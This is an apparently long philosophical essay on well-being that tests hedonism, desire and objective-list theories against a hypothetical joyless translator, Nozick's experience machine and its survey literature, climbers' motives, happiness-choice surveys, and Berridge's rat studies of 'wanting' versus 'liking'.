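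A list theorist should probably follow Hurka here. A theorist who says that counting is worthless because nobody needs the total will have trouble with golf, in which nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. Hurka and Tasioulas discuss games for this reason in *Games and the Good*, where Hurka argues that a game's goal is trivial and that the value of succeeding lies wholly in the process, partly because success is difficult. So the counter's success may be worth a little to him, say 5, which leaves him at −5, still far below the translator's +35. Keller, who thinks that achieving any goal is a benefit and that effort increases the benefit, would have no reason to put the two so far apart.

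### The good life that someone dislikes

Distinguishing the translator from the counter creates a difficulty. If a worthwhile achievement is good for someone whatever her attitude to it, then so are knowledge and friendship. A scientist might have made important discoveries, understand a great deal and have loyal friends, yet neither enjoy nor want any of it. Her work bores her, and she wishes her friends would stop calling. If the list contains only achievement, knowledge and friendship, she has an excellent life. This conflicts with Railton's requirement that what is good for someone should have some appeal for her.

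One reply is to put pleasure on the list, as Hooker does. The scientist then lacks one of the main goods. But if we simply add up the goods, enough discoveries would make up for any amount of misery. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, suggests that a list theorist do better by making the relative value of two goods depend on how much of each a person already has. Here is a simple formula of this kind, where $a$ is the amount of achievement in a life and $p$ the amount of pleasure:

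$$W = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{p}$$

If each good is scored by the square root of its amount, a life with 100 units of achievement and no pleasure scores 10. A life with 64 units of achievement and 36 of pleasure scores 8 + 6 = 14, although the units again add up to 100. For someone with a great deal of achievement and little pleasure, a small gain in pleasure is worth more than a large gain in achievement. This does not fully solve the problem, because 400 units of achievement and no pleasure score 20. Hurka admits that a joyless life could in theory still be ideal, but for most people the best available life would contain both achievement and pleasure.

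The other reply is to accept that the scientist benefits from things she dislikes. Hooker imagines a woman who for years resents a relationship she never chose, but finally sees that it was one of the best things in her life. He thinks the relationship was good for her all along, and would have been even if she had died without seeing this. Her distress was a real loss, but a separate one. On this view, the scientist's life strikes us as bad because we notice how unhappy she is and then overlook what she has gained.

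Hooker's example is persuasive partly because the woman changes her mind. The scientist never does, and it is much less clear that her friends' visits do her good. Even if the objection holds for her life, it does not obviously apply to the translator, who does not resent her work and would choose it again.

### Parfit's hybrid

Parfit suggested that hedonists and objective-list theorists might each be half right. Perhaps pleasure in worthless things has little or no value, and knowledge, rational activity, love and the awareness of beauty have little or no value without pleasure. A person's good would then consist in having both together. This relies on Moore's principle that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts.

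Other philosophers have defended similar views. Susan Wolf holds that a life has meaning when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Shelly Kagan explores the idea that well-being consists in enjoying things that are objectively good. Hurka calls such a theory radical if neither part has value alone, and moderate if each has some. He also points out that the pleasure must be in the worthwhile thing. Someone who is bored by a poem but enjoys eating chocolate while she reads it does not have the combination Parfit wanted.

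A radical hybrid theorist therefore has to disagree with Rawls about the happy grass-counter, whose pleasure is in something worthless. Hooker thinks this is a mistake. He argues that a man who starts having particularly pleasant dreams is at least slightly better off, even though the dreams have nothing to do with any worthwhile goal.

It is less clear what Parfit's suggestion implies about the translator, because he describes the missing half in two ways. He writes that worthwhile activities have no value if they are "entirely devoid of pleasure", but also that what is good is to engage in them while "strongly wanting" to do so. For Parfit these may come to much the same thing, since he explains pleasure in terms of wanting. For the translator they are very different. If we treat the card evenings as enjoyed friendship, and count tedium as bad in itself, the radical version adds one of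 these rows to the ledger:

| Account | Ten years of translating | Ten years of cards |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid that requires enjoyment | 0 − 10 = −10 | +30 |
| Hybrid that requires only strong wanting | 45 − 10 = +35 | +30 |

On the first reading, which is the usual one, the hybrid theorist reaches the same conclusion about her as the hedonist. Has he given a reason for this conclusion, or has he just defined "benefit" to include enjoyment?

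The hybrid theorist does have a reason, since a wholly joyless life seems poor however much it contains. But this is a judgement about whole lives, and he applies it to each good separately. The translator may have enjoyed her marriage, her garden and her holidays. A list theorist who includes pleasure and gives it extra weight where it is scarce can explain what is wrong with a joyless life without denying that one unenjoyed achievement was good for her.

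Railton's requirement applies to each good separately, and it supports asking for some favourable attitude, but the translator's belief in her work is enough to meet it. The hybrid theorist still needs a reason why only enjoyment would be enough.

Hurka's analysis makes such a reason harder to find. He argues that pleasure contributes to these wholes as a fitting response to something good, not simply as pleasure. Unpleasant attitudes can be fitting too, such as shame at a malicious desire, and he thinks they could in principle form valuable wholes in the same way. If fittingness is what matters, the translator's joyless conviction that the poem deserved her ten years seems to qualify. Hurka also suspects that these wholes may be worth no more than the sum of their parts. In that case, a translator who enjoyed her work would have an additional good, but the actual translator would keep the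 value of her achievement.

The case for requiring some favourable attitude is fairly good, but only the stricter requirement of enjoyment counts against her. The argument for that requirement is mostly circular.

### Poor in what?

List theorists and hybrid theorists assume that if the counter's life is poor, it is poor in well-being. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, denies this in defence of the desire theory. We can rank lives by their virtue, dignity, excellence or achievement, as well as by their well-being. He agrees that spending a lifetime throwing a ball against a wall would be pathetic, but he thinks that such a life, like the grass-counter's, can rank high in well-being even though it ranks low in excellence. We would probably harm the grass-counter if we stopped him from doing what he most wants.

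Heathwood also asks what "pointless" could mean here. The best candidate he finds is a lack of excellence, and he sees no reason why that should make the man worse off. The word can't mean that counting is a bad way of getting something else, because the man wants to count for its own sake, or that counting is morally neutral, because playing the piano and collecting stamps are morally neutral too.

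If Heathwood is right, Hooker's test of sympathy is unreliable. Hooker holds that it makes sense to feel sympathy for someone only if we think he is less well off than he might have been. Heathwood says that a man who gets exactly what he wants from a degrading pastime is well off, and also that it is a pity. Both reactions seem possible, and one could also find it a pity that a gifted pianist spends her life happily watching television.

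The claim that stopping the counter would harm him is convincing about Rawls's man, who loves counting, but less so about the man who gets only tedium from it. If someone locked the parks and the bored man spent his evenings playing cards instead, a plain desire theorist would have to say he was worse off by 60. On Heathwood's later view, that only genuine attraction matters, he would be better off by 40 if counting never appealed to him. That sounds right, but the view gives the same result for the translator if her poem never appealed to her.

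Other theorists can also give Heathwood's reply. *Achievement, wellbeing, and value* (2016) notes that people can sacrifice their well-being for an achievement, which suggests that something other than well-being, such as meaning, may make the achievement worthwhile. Kagan thinks that knowledge a person does not enjoy can make her life better without making her better off. A hedonist can say the same about the translation.

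## The experience machine: enjoyment without getting what one wants

The best-known objection to hedonism starts from a life opposite to the translator's, one full of enjoyment of things that aren't real. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose your next two years of experiences from a large library. While in the tank, you would not know you were there. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

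Nozick thought that we would refuse, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. And many people want contact with something deeper than a world that people have made. He then imagined other machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would bring about whatever you would have achieved in the world. He was most disturbed that all these machines would live our lives for us.

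### The argument in steps

Nozick's passage is short and he did not number his premises. Readers find different arguments in it, and *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) suggests that it may work like a Rorschach test. A common version runs as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain affect, in themselves, how well a life goes for the person who lives it.
2. A life in the machine would contain more pleasure and less pain than the same person's life outside.
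3. So if hedonism is true, the life in the machine would be better for her.
4. The life in the machine would not be better for her.
5. So hedonism is false.

Nozick stipulates the second premise, so the dispute is mostly about the fourth. The usual evidence for it is that most people would refuse to plug in. But the fact that people care about reality does not entail that reality is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore prefers to read the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is good for them. This inference is weaker the more plausible the rival explanations are.

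In the experience machine, the translator would have enjoyment without a translation, the reverse of her actual situation. Suppose she spent the same ten years plugged in, seeming to translate the poem and loving it, with a pleasure score of +60. Her desire for a real translation would still have a strength of 50, and she would falsely believe that she had made one.

| Account | Really translating, without enjoyment | Seeming to translate, in the machine |
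|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | −10 | +60 |
| Plain desire theory | 50 − 10 = +40 | 60 − 50 = +10 |
| Objective list | 45 − 10 = +35 | 60 + 0 = +60 |

The desire theorist prefers the real translation, because in the tank her desire for one is frustrated, even though she never finds out. The last row may be more surprising. Pleasure is on Hooker's list, so enough of it can make up for a missing achievement, although a fuller count would also subtract the friends and knowledge she would lose. Someone can therefore reject hedonism and still plug in, so the surveys are harder to interpret than they look.

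### Starting inside the machine

Most people turn down Nozick's offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put it to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. He had already argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains such refusals.

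Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias in 2010 by telling people that they were already in the machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling of his story, a man comes to your door and apologises because, by mistake, your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

De Brigard gave different versions of the scenario to groups of about two dozen students. When told that their real life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine (Rowland 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*). When it was a millionaire's life in Monaco, 50% did. When told only that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13%, but that figure comes from the prison version alone, where a bias is hardly needed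 to explain why people would stay.

The Monaco result is better evidence of attachment to the status quo. The people who stayed gave up wealth and reality to keep the life they had. But people in the prison version had the same attachment, so it cannot explain why 37 percentage points more of them stayed. They must also have cared about how pleasant the alternative was. And half of those offered Monaco were willing to leave the only life they had known, though the money may have attracted them more than reality did.

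Attachment to one's present life is also not always a bias. According to *Experience machine experiments*, Basil Smith has argued that people may reasonably want to keep the relationships they have, and someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she knows. Smith surveyed people in two countries, a more varied sample than De Brigard's students. He stressed that they would have to start life again in reality, and 71% chose to stay in the machine.

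### Boris, a pill and two equally happy lives

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger. The stranger, Boris, has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one of the two for good, and will not remember choosing. Weijers asked what Boris should do for his own sake, leaving aside his family and society. This time 54.5% said he should choose the machine, probably 42 students out of 77. Rowland gives the sample as 82, but no whole number of people is 54.5% of 82.

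Status quo bias probably explains only part of the nearly 40-point gap between answers to Nozick's original case and to the later Boris case. In an earlier run, in 2011, 75 of 124 students thought that Boris should choose the machine when he had already spent half his life in one, compared with 45 of 93 when someone had simply offered him a place in one. That 12-point difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance on Weijers's own test. Much of the larger gap probably comes from the other changes to the case. Choosing for a stranger makes people more detached, and Weijers's story gives them less reason to worry about dependants or faulty equipment. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine had given reasons that conflicted with the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

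Weijers concludes only that his cleaned-up case gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism. This seems right, because a split of 42 to 35 is close to even and his respondents were all students.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) instead changed the technology, offering a pill that would give people pleasant experiences. In their short version of Nozick's case, 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill changes more than the technology. Someone who takes it still sees the world as it is and lives among real people, and only her feelings no longer suit her circumstances. She could write a real novel and feel happier about it than it deserved. The result therefore suggests that many people who refuse the machine do not object to artificial pleasure itself, though they may object to what they would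 lose to get it.

In all these versions, one option offers more pleasure than the other. As Rowland points out, someone who chooses the machine for Boris may think that reality is good for people but that a great deal of pleasure is better. He calls this view Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism. To separate it from hedonism, he rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of them, 73 chose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant.

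Rowland did not let people answer that the choice made no difference, which is what a hedonist should say. According to the encyclopedia, this omission severely undermines the study. The damage is probably smaller, because people who saw no difference would presumably have split about equally between the two boxes, and only one of the 73, when explaining their choice in writing, said it made no difference.

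A better objection is what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem. When two lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one means giving up no pleasure. Suppose you are 95% sure that only pleasure matters, and think there is a 5% chance that reality is worth an extra 10 units. The real life then has an expected advantage of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, so even a nearly convinced hedonist should choose it. Most of Rowland's respondents did say that reality matters in itself, but the vote cannot show how much it matters to them.

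Philosophers do not seem much better at these questions than other people. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr gave several versions of the thought experiment to philosophers and laypeople, and the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent. Some people who refused the machine for themselves would have advised a stranger to enter it permanently. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the usual refusal to psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion. He adds that users of virtual worlds like Second Life find meaning in what they do there.

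The surveys give little support to the claim that the 84% who refuse Nozick's machine all do so because they think reality is good for them. Many are attached to the life they have, or do not trust the machine. But these explanations do not fit Rowland's respondents, who were choosing between two new lives for somebody else. Most people seem to give reality some weight, and about half of them let a large enough difference in pleasure outweigh it.

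### Wanted, or good for us?

A hedonist can reply, as he did to Butler, that people may want reality for its own sake even though it is not good for them in itself. Nozick's three reasons for refusing the machine are compatible with this reply, since they are mostly about what we want to do and to be. Some of the explanations Weijers collected also fit this reply well, such as "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". A person who says this is refusing out of duty, even though Nozick stipulated that nobody would need her.

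The reply is less convincing when the question is explicitly what would be best for Boris himself, or when it is applied to an example that Nozick added in 1989. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, but he never finds out that the critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. We would not wish such a life on our own children, and we usually wish for them what we think is good for them.

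The hedonist can say that parents also want their children to lead admirable lives. Heathwood judges deceived lives as he judged the grass-counter's, high in well-being and low on other scales. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that we prefer a real life to an identical simulated one because the real one does some good to others. That would not explain why it seems better for a man alone on an island to build a boat than only to seem to build one. Someone who still thinks the real boat makes the man better off has a reason to reject hedonism, but that reason is a judgement about the case, and a hedonist can disagree with it without making a logical mistake.

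### People who would like the tank

The plain desire theory seems to escape the objection for most people, who want to live in the real world, because plugging in would frustrate one of their strongest desires. But 16% of Weijers's students and 29% of Hindriks and Douven's respondents do want to plug in. For them, the theory implies that life in the tank may well be better. If our conviction that it is a poor life counts against hedonism, it should count against the plain desire theory too. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the common belief that the machine is a problem only for hedonists.

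Critics of desire theories also ask whether someone who accepts such a theory should try to acquire a desire for the machine. Suppose a pill could remove the translator's wish for a real translation and leave her caring only about her experiences. She would then lose both the +50 for really translating and the −50 for being deceived. Her totals would be −10 outside the machine and +60 inside it, the same as the hedonist's. So the theory seems to imply that she should take the pill and enter the machine.

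A desire theorist can resist this by counting desires that a person no longer has. The translator's old wish would then still be frustrated and subtract 50. But the theorist would also have to say that the birthday guest should hear rock and roll, even though he now prefers easy listening. The theorist could instead accept the advice and say that it sounds bad only because we judge it by our current desires. Heathwood mentions a more realistic version of the problem, in which a person who cannot get what he wants learns to want what he has. His situation seems unfortunate, even though he now gets everything he wants.

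In 1989 Nozick wrote that a connection to reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important, so his own case did not rest on desire. If he is right, people who would gladly plug into the machine are mistaken about their own good, and only an objective-list or hybrid theorist can easily say so.

### The stranger who recovers

In the machine, a person mistakenly believes that she has what she wants. Parfit's case is the reverse, because he wanted the sick stranger to recover and never heard that the stranger had. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan gives an odder example of someone who loves prime numbers and hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, the plain desire theory implies that his life is going better.

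Mark Overvold made Parfit's restriction to desires about one's own life more precise. On his version, a desire counts only if what the person wants could not be true at a given time unless she existed then. The stranger could recover even if Parfit did not exist, so the recovery does not benefit Parfit. This version also excludes anything that happens after a person's death, and it does not help with the case of the sports fan. Mark Lukas thinks no such restriction is needed, because Parfit is in fact better off when the stranger recovers.

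To repair the theory, Heathwood counts only satisfactions that the person is aware of. If someone wrote to Parfit with the good news, it would be much more plausible that he had gained something. The sports fan also benefits under this rule, as long as she hears the score.

However, the machine looks better again if a desire counts only when the person knows whether it has come true. In the tank, the translator does not know that her desire for a real translation is frustrated, so the 50 no longer counts against her. Her total rises from +10 to +60, which is more than the +40 for really translating the poem. In the version Heathwood defended first, believing that a desire has come true is enough, even if the belief is false. Her belief that she has finished the book then adds another 50, bringing her to +110. This version is a mental-state theory, because things outside her mind can affect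 her well-being only by changing what is in it.

One could require awareness for benefits but not for harms. The deceived translator would then lose her 50, and a woman whose husband had an affair would be worse off even if she never discovered it. But Parfit's life would also go worse if the stranger died and Parfit never heard of it, which is no easier to believe than that the stranger's recovery would benefit him. People who think that the hidden affair harms the wife, but that the stranger's recovery does nothing for Parfit, are probably distinguishing between what is part of a person's life, as her marriage is, and what is not, as with the stranger. This distinction leads back to Parfit's restriction and the problem of the sports fan.

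If satisfactions are worth more when the beliefs behind them are true, as Heathwood allows, a deluded life would be worse than the same life lived in reality. An extremely pleasant delusion could still be better than a dull reality. The theory would also no longer make well-being depend on mental states alone.

### What a refusal commits one to

Someone who refuses the machine because it would be bad for her thinks that pleasure is not enough for a good life. She need not think that anything can benefit her without pleasure, though she would have to think so to say that the translator gained by finishing. A hybrid theorist, who thinks that a person benefits only by enjoying something worthwhile, can consistently refuse the machine and deny that the translator benefited. Nozick came close to this position at the end of his 1989 discussion, where he wrote that we want a life to which happiness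 is a fitting response, and also want to respond to it with happiness. The translator may have such a life but does not respond to it with happiness.

Anyone who thinks that her ten joyless years were better for her than ten delighted years in the tank will find it harder to deny that she gained. The hybrid theorist scores the real decade at −10 because of the tedium, and pleasure in an illusion at 0 or more. To rank the real decade higher, he has to count the translation as a benefit or the deception as a harm that she never feels. The second option is consistent, but if he accepts unfelt harms, he needs some reason to reject unfelt benefits.

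A person's reason for refusing the machine also matters. A plain desire theorist objects that the translator would not get what she wants in the tank, so he must also accept that the real translation is good for her, even if she does not enjoy it. Someone who agrees with Nozick that actually doing things matters in itself should probably accept this too, since it would be odd if doing them mattered only when she enjoyed it. Someone who refuses because she is attached to her present life or distrusts the electrodes is not committed to any view about well-being, and the surveys suggest that many people refuse for reasons like these.

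## Climbers, survey respondents and rats: choosing and wanting without enjoying

Real people often choose things they do not expect to enjoy, and some have written about it at length. Their accounts are relevant to the case of the imaginary translator because Heathwood's first reply was that nobody could be like her.

### Misery on the mountain

When a reporter asked George Mallory why he wanted to climb Everest, he answered, "Because it is there." The American economist George Loewenstein took the title of his paper on why people climb, *Because It Is There* (1999), from this answer. Economists usually assume that people choose whatever gives them the most utility. Loewenstein argues that serious mountaineering does not fit this assumption if utility means the enjoyment of things like good meals and warm houses. Greenbook, a website for market researchers, uses the phrase "unrelenting misery"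 to sum up the experience he describes. Climbers are cold, hungry and exhausted, the altitude makes them ill, they risk frostbite and snow-blindness, and many of them die.

Loewenstein suggests that climbers have several motives other than pleasure. They want to prove something about themselves, both to others and to themselves, to finish what they have started, and to master a hostile place through skill. Some also find that hardship and danger give their lives meaning.

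The wish to finish can become hard to control. A climber who promised to turn back at two o'clock, but is still going up at four because the summit looks so close, is more like Locke's drunkard than like the translator. But a climber who plans an expedition for two years, knows from earlier ones how bad it will be, and would go again afterwards is much like the translator.

Climbers' books may make mountaineering look worse than it is, since a pleasant day gives the writer little to describe. The French politician Ramond de Carbonnières wrote in 1789 that the fatigues of the high mountains "are not without their pleasures" (quoted in Reynolds, *Because it's there — and all that*, 1978).

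Even a climber who hated every hour may be proud of the climb for the rest of her life. Her pride is a pleasure, so a hedonist has to count it, and it could easily outweigh her misery. Suppose she spends sixty equally miserable days on the mountain and then lives for another thirty years. Her pride makes up for the misery if it gives her, each year, as much pleasure as two of those days gave her misery. A climber like this does get enjoyment from her aim, but only after the climb.

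Loewenstein thinks that people are bad at recalling what cold, hunger and pain felt like. If a climber goes back because she remembers the view and has forgotten the cold, her forgetting does not make the first trip any more pleasant. It also weakens her endorsement of that trip, because she is judging it without all the facts, whereas the translator remembers the tedium well.

So a better example than most contented climbers would be someone who reached the top too tired to feel anything, takes no particular pride in the climb, remembers it accurately and does not regret going. Some climbers like this probably exist, but they have less reason than others to write about their climbs.

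### Which would you choose, and which would make you happier?

Climbers are unusual and may simply enjoy odd things. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people about more ordinary choices. They surveyed 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. Most respondents read about two options, then said which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

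One of the thirteen scenarios offers a choice between a job that pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and a job that pays $140,000 and leaves time for six. In Denver, 87% of respondents chose the job that they thought would make them happier. Another 12% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and 1% thought they would be happier with the money but would choose more sleep. Among the students, 23% would take the money even though they thought they would be happier with more sleep.

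Across all the scenarios, respondents chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. To check that the questions worked, the researchers included a choice between a free apple and a free orange, where only enjoyment should matter, and mismatches between choice and expected happiness fell to 5%. Mismatches were most common when students chose between two summer internships. Of the students who didn't expect to be equally happy in both, 35% would take a boring internship that helped their career over an interesting one they expected to make them happier.

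The boring internship is a weaker example than it looks, because people would take it for the sake of a later job that they might enjoy. A student who counted that enjoyment should have said that the boring internship would make her happier in the long run. But about half of these students had to say how happy they would be in the few minutes after choosing, so their answers leave out any pleasure the job might bring.

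The scenario closest to the translator's case concerns a painter. Benjamin and colleagues asked the Denver respondents to choose between two careers. They could paint in their own style for $40,000 a year, with less time for friends and family and fame only after their death, or earn $60,000 a year as a graphic designer and leave nothing behind. Only 2% of 422 people, or about eight, would choose to paint although they thought they would be happier as designers. Seven times as many would take the design job although they thought they would be happier painting.

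This suggests that people like the translator are rare. People who give up happiness more often do so for money. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, more people chose the option with more money than expected it to make them happier. People also give up happiness for their friends. When the students had to choose between a favourite musician's concert and a close friend's birthday dinner they had promised to attend, 15% of those who expected a difference in happiness would go to the dinner although they would be happier at the concert. Their choice is much like Gosling's visit to his depressed acquaintance.

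Benjamin and colleagues also had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, romance and social status, and estimated how strongly each aspect was associated with choice when the others stayed the same. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a rise of 0.46 points on a six-point scale of choice. The figure was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and one's family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. For the internships, though, adding them raised it from 24% to 37%.

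When the researchers asked the students about any mismatches they might have made, only 7% called them mistakes, as a hedonist might, though 23% thought they would regret them. The main results also did not change when the researchers left out cases of weakness of will, the 28% in which people said they would choose something other than what they would want themselves to choose.

Some of the mismatch comes from the survey itself. People who answer two similar questions in a row may think the researchers want two different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between choice and happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

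The choices were also hypothetical. In 2014 the same four economists published a study of a real choice. They surveyed several hundred American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of the hospitals where they wanted to train. Factors such as prestige carried different weight in the rankings than in the students' predictions of their own happiness. So the gap also appears in real choices, although the students were still only predicting how happy they would be.

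Neither study measured pleasure directly. In Denver, mismatches were less common when the question was about life satisfaction (11%) than when it was about happiness (17%), as one would expect if people count reaching their aims as part of a satisfying life, whether or not they enjoy it. But this also means that someone who picks the less "happy" option might still get plenty of pleasure from it.

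### "Wanting" and "liking"

Surveys depend on what people say about themselves. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have instead studied the brain processes behind motivation and pleasure, mostly in rats. They put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to show that they use the words narrowly. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts at a particular moment, as when the smell of frying onions makes you hungry. Someone can "want" a thing in this sense without having decided anything. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to the reward itself.

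Researchers measure "liking" by filming a rat's face and paws and counting its reactions in slow motion. A rat that tastes something sweet sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, while one that tastes something nasty gapes and shakes its head. Researchers measure "wanting" by how readily the rat approaches a cue, whether it sniffs and nibbles the cue, and how hard it will work for the reward.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the literature and tested rats whose dopamine they had depleted. They concluded that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, may produce the desire for a reward but does not produce the pleasure of it, although many people think of dopamine as the source of pleasure.

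The evidence from humans is mixed. In 2020 Sebastian Korb and colleagues gave each of 131 volunteers a drug that blocks dopamine, a drug that blocks the brain's opioids, or a placebo, and then offered them food and gentle touch. Both drugs reduced the effort people made to get these rewards, but only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions to receiving them. This fits the theory well, except that neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues found that people enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine and less after taking one that blocks it. Dopamine may therefore affect some human pleasures, even if it has little effect on a rat's pleasure in sugar.

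The rat evidence has complications too. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty taste reduced the activity of rats' dopamine cells when the rats had enough sodium, and sharply increased it when they were short of sodium. The cells' activity seems to depend on how good the salt tastes to the rat at the time, but the cells could be responding to pleasure that arises elsewhere in the brain rather than producing it.

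### A lever that meant salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested the common expectation that an animal is drawn to a cue because it has enjoyed what the cue predicts. They used twelve rats and a salt solution three times as strong as seawater. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered the salt into the rat's mouth. Another lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats had learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

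The researchers then gave the rats injections that made their bodies crave salt, a state they had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the salt lever without salt. The rats went to it the first time it appeared that day, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed a formula that allows for such a reversal. Leaving out rewards that come later, it amounts to

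$$\text{pull} = r + \log \kappa,$$

where $r$ is the value the animal has learned to expect and $\kappa$ depends on the present state of its body and brain. In the state in which it learned, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and the craving raises $\kappa$ to 20, the pull becomes about −2 + 3 = +1. The rat approaches the lever although all its memories of salt are bad.

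The experiment shows that an animal can "want" something it has never "liked", but not that it can keep "wanting" something it does not "like" once it has it. When the rats tasted the salt again later that day, they made about forty times as many pleasure reactions as before, so they enjoyed it in the craving state. Most had already made some of these reactions at the sight of the lever, before tasting anything.

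### A rod that gives shocks

In a later experiment, the reward never became pleasant, as far as anyone could tell. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used a virus to make some cells sensitive to light in the rats' central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and appetite. A laser switched these cells on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified rod.

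Rats in a comparison group, whose cells did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then avoided it. Many kicked bedding at it, as rats do to bury a threat. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched each time, then came back to sniff the rod and often to chew it. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, all five rats in the test climbed over it to reach the rod.

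Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and found that stimulating the cells with one type of dopamine receptor was enough to produce the effect. The stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than two in the comparison group. They took two or three on a day without the laser and about 11 when it came back on.

Enjoyment of the laser probably doesn't explain why the rats put up with the shocks. Some rats worked for the laser when it came without shocks, but others never did, and these were still strongly attracted to the rod. Any rat could also have got the laser without shocks by sitting close to the rod and not touching it, but none did. The stimulated rats were also no more attracted than the others to a harmless rod that switched on the laser.

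The laser might instead have dulled the pain, but the rats' flinching counts against this, as does how quickly they began to avoid the rod once the laser was off. Neither fact proves that they got no pleasure from the rod, because a person can flinch at a very hot curry and love it. Warlow and colleagues cite better evidence from an earlier experiment, although it involved sugar rather than the rod. The same kind of stimulation made rats pursue sugar more eagerly without increasing their pleasure reactions to its taste.

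It is also unclear what the rats "wanted". They did not throw themselves on the rod, and sometimes held back a paw as if to avoid a shock. Nguyen and Berridge think the rats were attracted to the rod as an object and may have found the shocks as unpleasant as ever. This matters for Heathwood's view that anyone who is genuinely attracted to a thing, and believes she has it, takes pleasure in it. He could reply that the rats were attracted to the rod but not to being shocked by it, or that the pull of a cue is not what he means by attraction.

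### Reflection, pull and pleasure

People usually feel drawn to what they choose on reflection and enjoy it when they get it, but the three can come apart:

| Case | Chosen on reflection | Felt pull | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber in a storm | Yes | Perhaps only towards the tent | None yet, perhaps pride later |
| Student who would take the boring internship | Yes, in a survey | Probably weak | Less than the alternative, she expects |
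| Rat at the shock rod | No | Very strong | Apparently none |
| The translator | Yes | Depends how one describes her | None |

The rats are a good model of compulsion. They had no view about whether touching the rod was worthwhile, and they lost interest once the laser was off. The experiments may help explain why an addict keeps taking a drug he no longer enjoys. We can learn little from them about someone who adopts an aim for reasons and stands by it, because nothing in the rats' behaviour corresponds to that.

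The research does give us a reason to doubt self-descriptions like the translator's. A person who feels a strong pull may invent reasons for following it and sincerely believe them. One way to check for this is to see whether her attachment to the aim depends on her state and surroundings. A smoker's desire for a cigarette rises and falls with stress, the time of day and the sight of other people smoking. If a translator still thinks her project worthwhile on holiday, when she is rested and has no dictionary in sight, a cue probably isn't what keeps her working on it.

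The climbers and the survey respondents are more like the translator than the rats are. Neither group matches her exactly, because many climbers are proud afterwards and the respondents were only predicting. Still, both groups make it hard to believe that people always choose what they expect to enjoy most. Hedonists about well-being don't need that claim, because it is about motives.

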